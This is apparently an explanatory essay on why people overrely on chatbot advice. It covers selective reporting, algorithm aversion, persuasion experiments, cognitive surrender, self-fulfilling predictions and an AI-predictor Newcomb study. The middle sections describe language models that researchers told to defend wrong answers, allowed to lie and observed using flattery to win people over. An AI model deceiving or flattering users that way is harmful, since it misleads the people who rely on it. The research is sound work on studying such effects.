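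The people in Hong and Henrich's simulation do not make this correction. With a true success rate of 0.1, their average belief was 0.092 when the benefit was five times the cost, 0.145 when it was ten times and 0.136 when it was twenty times. The differences are small, and belief did not keep rising as the cost fell relative to the benefit. The effect is larger when people give a lot of weight to what others do. Seeing what others do can also lower belief, because few people use a practice whose cost is high for what it offers, and newcomers take this as a sign that it doesn't work.

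Henrich had earlier argued that people should trust others' stated beliefs more when those people also take on a burden they would not accept without the belief. By this standard, a Nuosu family that sacrifices a $500 sheep on a diviner's advice gives much better evidence of belief than one that asks a neighbor for a free egg reading. But the sacrifice is evidence only of what the family believes, and that belief does not show that divination is accurate if the family was itself persuaded by selective stories.

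Asking a chatbot takes a few seconds, which puts it near the bottom of the table. About half of American adults use chatbots, but because asking takes so little effort, this is very weak evidence that they trust the answers, and even weaker evidence that they trust them on a particular subject such as marriage. Acting on the advice can mean giving up much more. A friend who resigns because a chatbot recommended it shows more trust than one who only asks, unless the friend was going to resign anyway. But other people usually see only that someone uses a chatbot, not which answers that person follows.

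Users can also come to believe more strongly in a remedy because it seems harmless. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014) describes an experiment in which people could use a fictitious medicine that did nothing. People used it more often when they thought it had no side effects, and the more often they used it, the more likely they were to believe that it worked. Suppose that 70% of headaches pass within a day with or without treatment. Someone who takes a harmless pill for 90 headaches out of 100 will see 63 of them pass after a pill, but will have only ten untreated headaches for comparison. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about almost every decision will see many turn out well that would have done so anyway, and will have few unaided decisions to compare them with.

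### What people tell each other about chatbots

People who use AI for fortune-telling compare their readings online, but researchers can't tell from these comments how many failures people leave out, because nobody knows how many of the readings came true. To measure the bias, researchers could ask a group of users to record each piece of advice and how it turned out, then check which cases the users posted or mentioned to friends.

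People may also report AI's failures more than its successes. Its mistakes make good news stories. In 2023, newspapers around the world reported that a New York judge had fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Hong points out that people tend to give bad information more weight than good when they choose news and form impressions of others, and asks how this fits with the selective reporting of diviners' successes. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* found that urban legends in the English-speaking West leaned toward warnings of danger.

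This kind of publicity could make chatbots seem less accurate than they are, because news stories report their mistakes and not their correct answers. In 2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If only one reply in a million contained a newsworthy mistake, reporters would still have at least 2,500 to choose from every day. Reviews of the Atkins diet are also a skewed sample, but they make the diet seem more effective than it is.

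The two biases can exist together because different people tell the stories. De Barra and colleagues suggest that patients may keep quiet about a useless treatment because they are embarrassed to have tried it. Someone who regrets leaving a good job on a chatbot's advice may feel the same, but a journalist reporting that someone else relied on court cases a chatbot invented has no such reason to keep quiet.

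The kind of question probably matters too. Anyone can look up a court case and find that it does not exist, but advice about leaving a partner is much harder to check. Chatbots may therefore have a worse reputation than they deserve on questions where mistakes are easy to prove, and a better one than they deserve on personal questions. This is a guess from the incentives, not a measured result. If it is right, a user who has read about the lawyers may check every citation and still accept advice about a marriage without questioning it.

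Hong argues that science reduces selective reporting by replacing anecdotes with controlled trials, which also count the patients who did not improve. Scientists also leave out disappointing results, and some now register their plans in advance to make this harder. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, also reduce selective reporting because they count every answer, right or wrong. But most benchmarks use questions with agreed answers, so they correct people's impressions of a chatbot mainly on subjects where people could already catch its mistakes.

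## What people do when the adviser is repeatedly wrong

Selective stories help explain why people trust an adviser whose failures they never hear about, but not what people do after they see the failures themselves. Experiments can test this because researchers control how often the adviser is wrong and whether participants find out. Early experiments suggested that people abandon a faulty machine too quickly. Newer experiments with chatbots suggest that people often keep following wrong advice unless someone shows them the correct answers.

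### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict from application forms how well business students had done in their degree. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and had to choose beforehand whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw a series of the model's predictions next to the students' actual results.

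The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, and in the two about air travel, the humans' errors were nearly twice as large. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, and even they generally chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but in the human forecaster in only one.

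High expectations may have contributed. In one study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to predict the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 US states by number of airline passengers, but it got 6 right.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite: people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. They noted that earlier results had been mixed, with people relying on friends rather than software to recommend books, movies and jokes, for instance. Aversion and appreciation are compatible if people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes.

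Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they had not seen. Their participants saw the true result beside every prediction. This is ground-truth feedback, which means learning the correct answer after making a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot about a marriage rarely gets this feedback.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens with and without this feedback. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. It falls, but only 19% of a trial group got this right.

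Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. These covered four answers the participant had felt very sure of, two right and two wrong. An adviser that was always wrong therefore opposed the two right answers and agreed with the two wrong ones.

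Participants in the feedback conditions saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the others went straight to the next question. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, to test how much influence it still had.

The four experiments differed in their participants, their feedback and their choice of fifth question:

- Experiment 1 gave feedback to 123 students. The fifth question was one they had felt very unsure about.
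- Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students and no feedback.
- Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was one they had answered correctly and with about 95% confidence, so the adviser was always wrong about it, whatever its record. About half the students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.
- Experiment 4 gave feedback to adults recruited online, and compared a language model with human advisers. Participants had felt sure of their answer to the fifth question, whether it was right or wrong.

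The table shows how many participants ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question after a conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
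| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People followed a model with a good record much more often than one with a bad record when they got feedback, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong model persuaded more people than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but that gap could easily be chance.

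Everyone counted in the 67% in Experiment 3 gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it also seems to have made them more likely to follow a good adviser when it made its first mistake. Following it may have been reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so on these puzzles an adviser that had already given four correct answers was a better guide than a feeling of certainty.

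Most of the participants' trust in the adviser was there from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as the adviser proved itself. In Experiment 4, the language model persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, when it had no track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, but the rise was not statistically significant. A second comparison, which accounted for correct answers being easier to defend, did find a rise, from 74% to 90%.

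In Experiment 3, 42% of people followed the adviser on the fifth question after a conversation, compared with 17% who followed a one-line hint that simply stated an answer. Feedback also affected whether people followed hints, since 25% did so when the source had always been right and 6% when it had always been wrong. People can therefore learn from an adviser's track record without any rapport with the adviser.

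Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. When the model flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of success were about two and a half times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Why unsure people followed a bad adviser

In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed a model on the fifth question after seeing it be wrong four times in a row. They had learned something from its mistakes, since the share who followed it when it disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The share rose again on the fifth question because participants were close to guessing, whereas they had felt sure of their earlier answers.

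Their average confidence in their answer to this question was only 21 out of 100. Jones and colleagues assumed that a person with no confidence would switch half the time without any persuasion, and that a fully confident person would never switch. By this rule, about 40% ((1 − 0.21)/2) of participants would have changed their answer anyway. The bad adviser's influence is the difference between 40% and 61%, which is still too large to be explained by chance.

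Whether these people reasoned badly depends on what they believed about the adviser at first. Suppose a woman is 60% sure of her answer and thinks the adviser's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After four errors, she should think it has a one in six chance of being right next time. If it then disagrees with her, she should become about 88% sure of her own answer. But suppose she believes it is a chatbot that has already given her 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Four more errors lower its success rate only to 87%, so she should switch to its answer.

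The second case may describe some participants, since most people in Experiment 4 recognized the language model as an AI, but it does not fit the average participant in Experiment 1. After the conversations, those with the always-wrong adviser rated it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and 5.6 out of 7 for how often it had been wrong. Many of them must have relied on an adviser they did not trust.

More likely, they had no way to counter the adviser's argument. A student who can't remember how floating objects displace water has only a vague hunch about the canoe, while the adviser offers a fluent explanation and answers every objection. Even if the student knows that the adviser's last four explanations were wrong, they may find no fault in the fifth.

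When there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the client can pick the other answer. To do this with confidence, participants needed to realize that the errors were deliberate. They rated honest error and instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A participant who thought the adviser was honestly mistaken about probability might reasonably have hoped that it knew more about canoes.

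### Human advisers

Across all conversations in Experiment 4, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts. The researchers assigned them an answer to defend, and 48% of the time that answer differed from their own.

Even when arguing for the correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 is more persuasive about physics puzzles than a randomly chosen stranger, but we can't infer from it how GPT-5 would compare with a physics teacher.

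A good record helped the language model much more than it helped the human advisers. Participants noticed when human advisers had been right, but did not rate them as more reliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that poor explanations may have cancelled the benefit of correct answers. People may also expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so give more weight to its past results. This would fit the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that mistakes reduce people's confidence in a statistical model more than in a human. Even so, the language model that had been right half the time persuaded at least as many people as human advisers who had been right every time.

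### Errors that nobody notices

An error is visible in principle if the user has everything needed to find it, but it can affect the user's trust only if the user notices it. For example, a travel plan might have the first train arriving at 2:25 and the connecting train leaving at 2:10. Both times are on the screen, but a traveler who looks only at the price will miss the problem and go on trusting the plan.

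In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this with explanations of moral judgments. Each of 800 participants saw a picture with a short description of a situation, a verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation from an AI model. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves, or mentioned something not in the picture. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

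People who noticed an error in an explanation rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12. The average for explanations with no error was 3.23, so errors that people missed barely lowered their trust.

About 69% of participants spotted contradictions and 66% spotted invented details, but only 39% spotted omissions, which leave nothing on the page to notice. The true rates are probably lower, because 15.5% of participants also reported an error when there was none. If the same share would have objected to any explanation, only about 28% really detected the omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault the researchers found in ordinary explanations from six AI models.

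Confident wording made errors harder to notice. Participants reported an error in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "without doubt", and in 50.4% of those with words such as "might". The wording had no clear effect on how much they trusted the system. Length and density may matter too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and let well-written wrong answers pass.

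The trust ratings do not prove that noticing an error caused people to lose trust. Park and colleagues could decide which explanations contained errors, but not who would notice them. Someone who already distrusted AI, or disliked the verdict, may have read the explanation more critically and found more to object to. The researchers also asked everyone whether the explanation contained an error. A person reading a chatbot's reply at home gets no such prompt and may miss more errors.

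People may reject an adviser's false answer without trusting the adviser less. In Experiment 3 of Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback resisted many false claims in the first four conversations. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% if it was false. Yet on the fifth question, the model that had made all the false claims did no worse than the other model. Participants may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

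Horton complained that nobody counted the failures of the sick man's diviners. These students would have found it harder to keep count, because disagreeing with the adviser did not show them which side was wrong. A man who rejects a chatbot's account of why his sister is angry has the same difficulty. He may treat the account as just another way of seeing the situation, and still ask the chatbot about his brother.

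Knowledge of the subject helps only to a limited extent. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones when the participant was 90% confident, and about one point when 50% confident. Students who rated themselves as experts in a subject gave more accurate answers at first, but were no better at resisting the adviser. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

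### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants decide whether to consult an adviser, unlike the experiments so far, in which people could not avoid one. They call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as an accountant does with a calculator.

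Participants worked on seven problems designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the first study, two thirds of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot on each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on a little over half the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

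Participants without a chatbot solved 46% of the problems. Those with one solved 71% when it would give the correct answer and 32% when it would give a wrong one. Both figures include problems on which participants never opened the chatbot. Participants with a chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot would give wrong answers to more of their problems.

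The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The drop in accuracy gives a better estimate. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points, although people opened it on only 53% of those problems. If it had no effect when they left it closed, it kept them from answering correctly about 27% of the times they consulted it. This is still a serious effect, but it is only about a third of the rate at which they followed wrong advice.

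It is also unclear how many people surrendered in the full sense, because Shaw and Nave infer a lack of scrutiny mainly from people's answers. Someone who read the explanation carefully, tried to check it and failed to find the mistake would count as having surrendered, as would someone who copied the answer without reading the question.

In another of their studies, half the participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Because the same people received both money and feedback, the study can't show which mattered. This group also worked harder in general. On a problem without the chatbot, 64% of them were right, compared with 42% of the others. When the chatbot was faulty, the figures were 46% and 31%. Money and feedback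 made people better at the problems with or without the chatbot, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm done by its wrong answers.

Feedback may have worked less well here than for Jones and colleagues because the chatbot was right about half the time. Users who see a mixture of right and wrong answers can tell that some of the advice is bad, but not which advice to reject, whereas four wrong answers in a row suggest that the adviser is useless.

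### From puzzles to everyday questions

The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues tested students from one American university, who were about 21 years old on average. The fourth tested adults with an average age of 37. These adults also responded to feedback, but all of them received it, so nobody has shown that older adults ignore an adviser's record when they get no feedback, although it would be surprising if only students did.

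The sessions were short. In the first experiment, participants had five conversations with the adviser in one sitting, each lasting just over a minute on average. Someone who uses a chatbot for a year has many more chances to notice its mistakes, but also more time to form a habit of asking it. These effects could counteract each other, so it is hard to predict how longer use would change the results. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and might have taken more care over a decision about their own savings.

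The researchers deliberately chose hard puzzles. Participants at first got about half of them right, no better than guessing between two options. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a common drug has much more knowledge to check the reply against than they did. But people usually consult an adviser about things they don't know, and in that respect the puzzles are more like ordinary questions than the nurse's question is.

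The most artificial feature was that the models had to defend an assigned answer. Ordinary chatbots make mistakes without being told to, and are seldom wrong about everything. Some of the assigned answers were so hard to defend that the deception failed. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as large as on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations.

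GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment and never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes given up on the remaining questions too. Users may find it harder to expose a false answer by arguing with newer models.

The feedback was also artificial, because it was immediate and participants had no reason to doubt it. Outside the laboratory, even a clear outcome may not settle whether the advice was good. If a man turns down a job on a chatbot's advice and his current employer then goes bankrupt, he still won't know how the other job would have turned out.

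## How a prediction changes the person it is about

Believing a chatbot's prediction that a marriage will fail may help to end the marriage. Believing a weather forecast has no effect on the rain, just as believing a chatbot's wrong answer about a canoe has no effect on the water in the pool. But a woman who hears that she will fail her driving test may practice harder, or she may sleep badly and drive worse. In either case, her result will not show how accurate the forecast would have been if she had never heard it.

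In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) gave that name to a prediction that starts out false but comes true because people believe it and act on it. His example was a sound bank in 1932 that failed because its depositors heard a rumor that it was insolvent and rushed to withdraw their money. Astronomers' predictions, by contrast, don't change the orbit of Halley's comet. Merton also mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people react to it. For example, a learner driver who is warned that she will fail her test might practice until she passes.

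Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved must think their belief merely reflected the facts. Suppose a diviner tells a man that his brother resents him. The man turns cold, the brother comes to resent it, and the man concludes that the diviner saw the truth. To find out whether the prophecy fulfilled itself, one would have to know how the brother would have behaved if the diviner had said something kinder. That is rarely possible, and real cases may be less common than plausible stories about them. Biggs reports little evidence, for example, that runs often ruined solvent American banks, even in the panic of 1932. The banks that failed in those years were mostly already in worse condition than the banks that survived.

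### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it describes. Sometimes that influence is the purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition early enough to prevent it. If the condition is prevented, the useful prediction will look wrong.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people could react to a published forecast in ways that made it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts how Herbert Simon and other economists answered Morgenstern in 1954 by proving that a forecaster who allows for people's reactions can still find a forecast that comes true. Suppose a student relaxes when she hears good news, so that if an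 adviser puts her chance of passing an exam at *p*, her real chance becomes 0.9 − 0.5*p*. If the adviser says 90%, her chance becomes 45%, and if the adviser says 20%, it becomes 80%. But if the adviser says 60%, her chance becomes 60%, so the forecast is correct.

Perdomo shows that algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them, but that these forecasts can still be bad. Imagine couples who believe a chatbot so completely that their chance of staying together becomes whatever it predicts. If it predicts a 50% chance for every couple, half will separate, and if it predicts 100%, none will. Both forecasts would be accurate even if the chatbot had no information about the couples. An adviser's good record is therefore weaker evidence of insight when the predictions were about the people who heard them.

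### Newcomb's problem

People can also react to a prediction without knowing what it is. Philosophers have argued about such a case since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A person may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted they would take both.

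The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two ways to reason about the choice. In causal reasoning, a person considers what the choice can cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and the choice can't change that, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. In evidential reasoning, the person also treats the choice as a sign of what the predictor did. Most people who take only the closed box find $1 million in it, and most who take both find it empty, so someone who wants to be rich should hope to discover that they are the kind of person who takes only the closed box.

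The causal argument has the same form as a bad excuse for not studying. A student might say that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. She overlooks the fact that studying changes her chance of passing. Defenders of causal reasoning say the argument works for the boxes because the choice doesn't affect their contents.

Nozick found that people divided almost evenly over whether to take one box or both, with many on each side thinking the other side silly. According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), whose co-author Benford worked with Newcomb, Newcomb would have taken just the closed box. People who agree with him point out that those who take one box end up richer. The usual reply is that the game rewards irrational people, each of whom could still have had another $1,000. A compromise is that before the predictor looks, it is rational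 to become a person who takes one box, but once the prediction is fixed, it is rational to take both.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks the choice between one box and two depends on how the predictor works. If it uses statistical patterns and is good but imperfect, he thinks people should take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate a person's thoughts. Someone making the choice could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box. In that case, Neal recommends taking one box on causal grounds too.

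### What people did when an AI was the predictor

Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the puzzle into an experiment in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, which reports four online studies with 1,305 participants in total. In the version with real money, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only B, and nothing otherwise.

| Choice | AI predicted B alone | AI predicted both |
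|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $3 | $0 |
| Take both | $4 | $1 |

The researchers told participants that the contents of Box B were final, but did not tell them how accurate the AI was. No AI actually predicted anything. In Study 1, the program always "predicted" B alone, so everyone who took B alone received $3 when they could have had $4.

In that study, 41 of 100 people took B alone when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In Study 2, the share was 45% for people who only read that an AI had made a prediction, 42% for people who first chatted with one, and 15.3% with a random generator. The chat resembled a fortune-teller's reading. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to make each person feel understood, ask about their last expensive purchase and their belief in luck, and finish by saying that it now knew what they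 would do. Chatting had no detectable effect beyond that of reading that an AI had made a prediction.

Across both studies, the odds of taking B alone were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with the random device. Odds are the number of people who took B alone divided by the number who did not, so this does not mean that 3.39 times as many people took B alone. The ratio was about 2.0 in Study 1 and 4.3 in Study 2, mainly because fewer people took B alone with the random device in Study 2.

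Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. That figure is probably too high, because between 15% and 26% gave up the dollar even when nothing had predicted their choice. Some of them may have misunderstood the game or enjoyed the gamble, and the AI groups must have included similar people. Believing that an AI had predicted their choice accounts for the difference between the groups, which was 15 percentage points in Study 1 and about 28 in Study 2.

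The researchers calculate that taking B alone reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. About 42.9% of people in the AI groups took B alone, which meant giving up $1. If Box B is always full, they lose a quarter of the $4 they could have had, and if it is always empty, they lose all of the $1 they could have had. This range assumes that the program makes the same prediction for everyone. With a perfect predictor, people who took B alone would earn $3 and the others would earn $1.

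Study 3 replaced the money with imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire a candidate, based on a prediction of whether the candidate would interview elsewhere. A second company now offers the candidate an interview, and declining it corresponds to taking B alone. Across three such stories, people made the equivalent choice 26.7% of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. Evidently, people react to human predictions too. The human experts were experienced managers or administrators, and some participants may have wanted to show loyalty to them, which would make less sense with software.

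### The two-thirds threshold

Even a person who reasons evidentially should take B alone only if the predictor is accurate enough. Let *p* be the chance that it predicts correctly, whichever choice the person makes. Someone who takes B alone can expect 3*p* dollars. Someone who takes both gets $1, plus another $3 if the predictor is wrong, so they can expect 1 + 3(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, dollars. Taking B alone is better when 3*p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, which is when *p* is above two thirds.

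In Newcomb's original puzzle, the predictor only has to be right 50.05% of the time for giving up the sure $1,000 to be the better bet, because $1,000 is so small compared with the $1 million prize. The experiment used a much smaller prize, so participants needed more faith in the predictor to make the same choice.

After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would predict their choice. The average estimate was about 62% for the AI and about 50% for the random generator. At 62%, taking only box B is worth $1.86 on average and taking both boxes is worth $2.14, so a person with that estimate should take both boxes on either kind of reasoning.

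On average, participants expected the AI to do better than chance, although they had no evidence that it could. This average does not show that those who took B alone had miscalculated. If half the participants had put the AI's accuracy at 84% and half at 40%, the average would still have been 62%, but the first half would have been above the threshold.

The question also couldn't settle the matter because it asked only about the option the person had chosen. Someone might think that the AI correctly predicts the choices of 62% of people who take B alone and 80% of people who take both boxes. For that person, B alone is worth $1.86 on average and both boxes are worth $1.60. B alone is worth more when the two rates add up to more than 133%, but participants gave only one of the rates.

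The study found no significant difference between people who took B alone and people who took both in how often they thought the AI was right, which suggests that confidence in the AI is not the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado conclude that people also differ in how far they treat a choice as carrying out something they were already going to do. Of two people who both think the AI is right 75% of the time, one may take B alone because she feels that her choice will reveal what the AI foresaw, while the other may take both because she feels that she could still do either without changing what is in the box. The researchers call the combination of confidence in the AI and the feeling of carrying out a foreseen choice "predictive binding". A statistical model that included both fitted the choices best, but it left about a 17% chance that the AI did not strengthen that feeling.

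### How a fixed prediction became more accurate

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the contents of Box B after each one. The program predicted B alone every time for 100 of them and both boxes every time for the other 101. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, because more people chose what it had predicted.

The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, where its accuracy went from 48.5% to 69.3%. The totals imply that its accuracy in the other group fell from about 53% to 49%. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling dynamic. The payoffs offer a simpler explanation than belief in the AI's powers. Box B was always empty in the first group, so people who took it alone got nothing and had good reason to take the guaranteed dollar next time. But a participant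 who noticed only that the AI was getting better might well have thought that it was getting to know them. Merton warned that a prophet will cite the outcome as proof that he was right all along.

In the other group, Box B was always full, yet about half the people kept giving up the dollar in Box A. Someone who took only B in every round won $3 and saw the AI predict correctly each time. Only people who tried taking both boxes could learn that B was full either way.

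When the program always predicted both boxes, 30.6% of people still took B alone in the fifth and last round, twice the 15.3% who did so with the random generator in Study 2. Naito and Shirado present this as persistence after five failed predictions, but participants had seen only four results before their fifth choice. The 30.6% is also a share of the whole group, including people who had taken both boxes in earlier rounds and so had seen correct predictions. The random-generator group chose only once, so a better comparison group would have played five rounds with a random device that happened to leave Box B empty every time.

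### Whether giving up the dollar was irrational

Naito and Shirado argue that giving up a guaranteed reward can make sense to someone who thinks the prediction and the choice are linked, and they do not call their participants irrational. Philosophers who favor evidential reasoning would agree if that person also thought the AI was accurate enough. The participants' beliefs about the AI are easier to criticize than their reasoning, because nobody had shown them that it could predict anything. Neal's argument leaves less room to defend their choice, because it supports taking both boxes with any predictor that relies on ordinary statistics.

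People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire, which covered awareness, use and evaluation of AI, were more likely to take B alone. This counts against the idea that only people who know little about AI behave this way. Perhaps those who know more have also seen more software that predicts what people will buy or watch. The finding is tentative because the researchers looked at many characteristics without a specific hypothesis, and participants rated themselves on the questionnaire. People more willing to take risks were also more likely to take B alone, but beliefs about free will were not associated with the choice.

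### From one dollar to love, work and health

With only a dollar at stake, some participants may have taken B alone out of curiosity. Larger stakes could make people think harder, but the ratio between the two rewards also matters. If the guaranteed reward were worth half the uncertain one, the threshold would rise from two thirds to three quarters. Naito and Shirado do not claim that their result carries over directly to social life, where norms and other people's plans also affect what people do.

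Personal predictions also differ from the experiment because their outcome is usually still open, whereas the experiment's was already sealed in a box. If a chatbot tells a woman that her partner will leave, she may stop confiding in him, and he may leave because of it. Even someone who considers only what their actions can cause should take this into account, because her behavior can affect the result. The box experiment does not show how often such predictions change relationships, because its participants had no partner who could respond and did not know the prediction when they chose.

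The evidence about work and study is better, although it concerns teachers' expectations rather than machines' predictions. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers picked students at random and told their teachers that these students had unusual potential. Under the best conditions, 63% of them later scored above the other students' median on an IQ test. Among trainees in the Israeli army, the effect of instructors' expectations was more than twice as large. Teachers and instructors can give students they consider promising harder material and more encouragement, which a chatbot's user may not get from anyone. In schools, the effects seem to fade in later years.

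In medicine, a prediction can affect patients by changing what they expect. Biggs reports that dummy treatments reduced pain by about a quarter of a standard deviation in ordinary trials, where patients knew they might not be getting the real drug. When researchers told people they were receiving an effective painkiller, the reduction was about three times as large. The evidence is strongest for pain, depression and anxiety, which patients report themselves, so it gives no reason to think that an optimistic prediction would shrink a tumor.

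People may also change their behavior to get a good sign about their health, as evidential reasoning would suggest. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 students hold an arm in very cold water before and after exercise. They told the students that a change in how long they could bear it indicated how healthy their hearts were. The students tended to shift their times in the healthy direction, although this could not improve their hearts. According to the Stanford University News Service, the researchers also found evidence that students deceived themselves into believing they had not tried to influence the result. Asking chatbot users whether a prediction changed what they did may therefore miss some of its effect.

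## How overreliance can be measured

People may not notice that advice has influenced them, so to measure overreliance, researchers need to observe what people do with advice and find out what they would have done without it. They also need to know whether the advice was wrong.

### What questionnaires, usage counts and agreement miss

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people how much they trust a system or intend to rely on it. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the answers correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often people followed the AI's advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Even answers that matched behavior perfectly would not measure overreliance, because following good advice is also reliance. Trust ratings may also reflect whether people like the verdict. In Park and colleagues'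 study of moral judgments, trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82).

Usage counts don't measure what people do with the answers. One man may ask a chatbot for 50 spreadsheet formulas a day and test every one, while another asks once whether to stop taking a medicine and then stops. The second man is in more danger despite his lower count.

Raw agreement is the share of decisions that match the system's advice. It can be high even if the advice has no influence. If a doctor and a program each get 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their errors are independent, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) even if the doctor never sees the program's advice.

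### Answering before and after advice

The usual solution is to have people answer a question, see the advice, and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that distinguished following good advice from following bad advice, and 20 used this design. Jones and colleagues used a version in which people discussed the question with the adviser between their two answers.

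The first answer shows what the person would have said alone. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already agrees with the advice. Suppose a student wrongly thinks that the water in the pool will rise, a chatbot says the same, and the student keeps the answer. About ten of the studies in the review used a measure that counts this as overreliance, and another ten used one that leaves it out, so two studies can report different rates of overreliance for people who behaved identically. Leaving it out seems better because the student was already wrong before seeing the advice, although the chatbot's agreement may have discouraged the student from looking the answer up.

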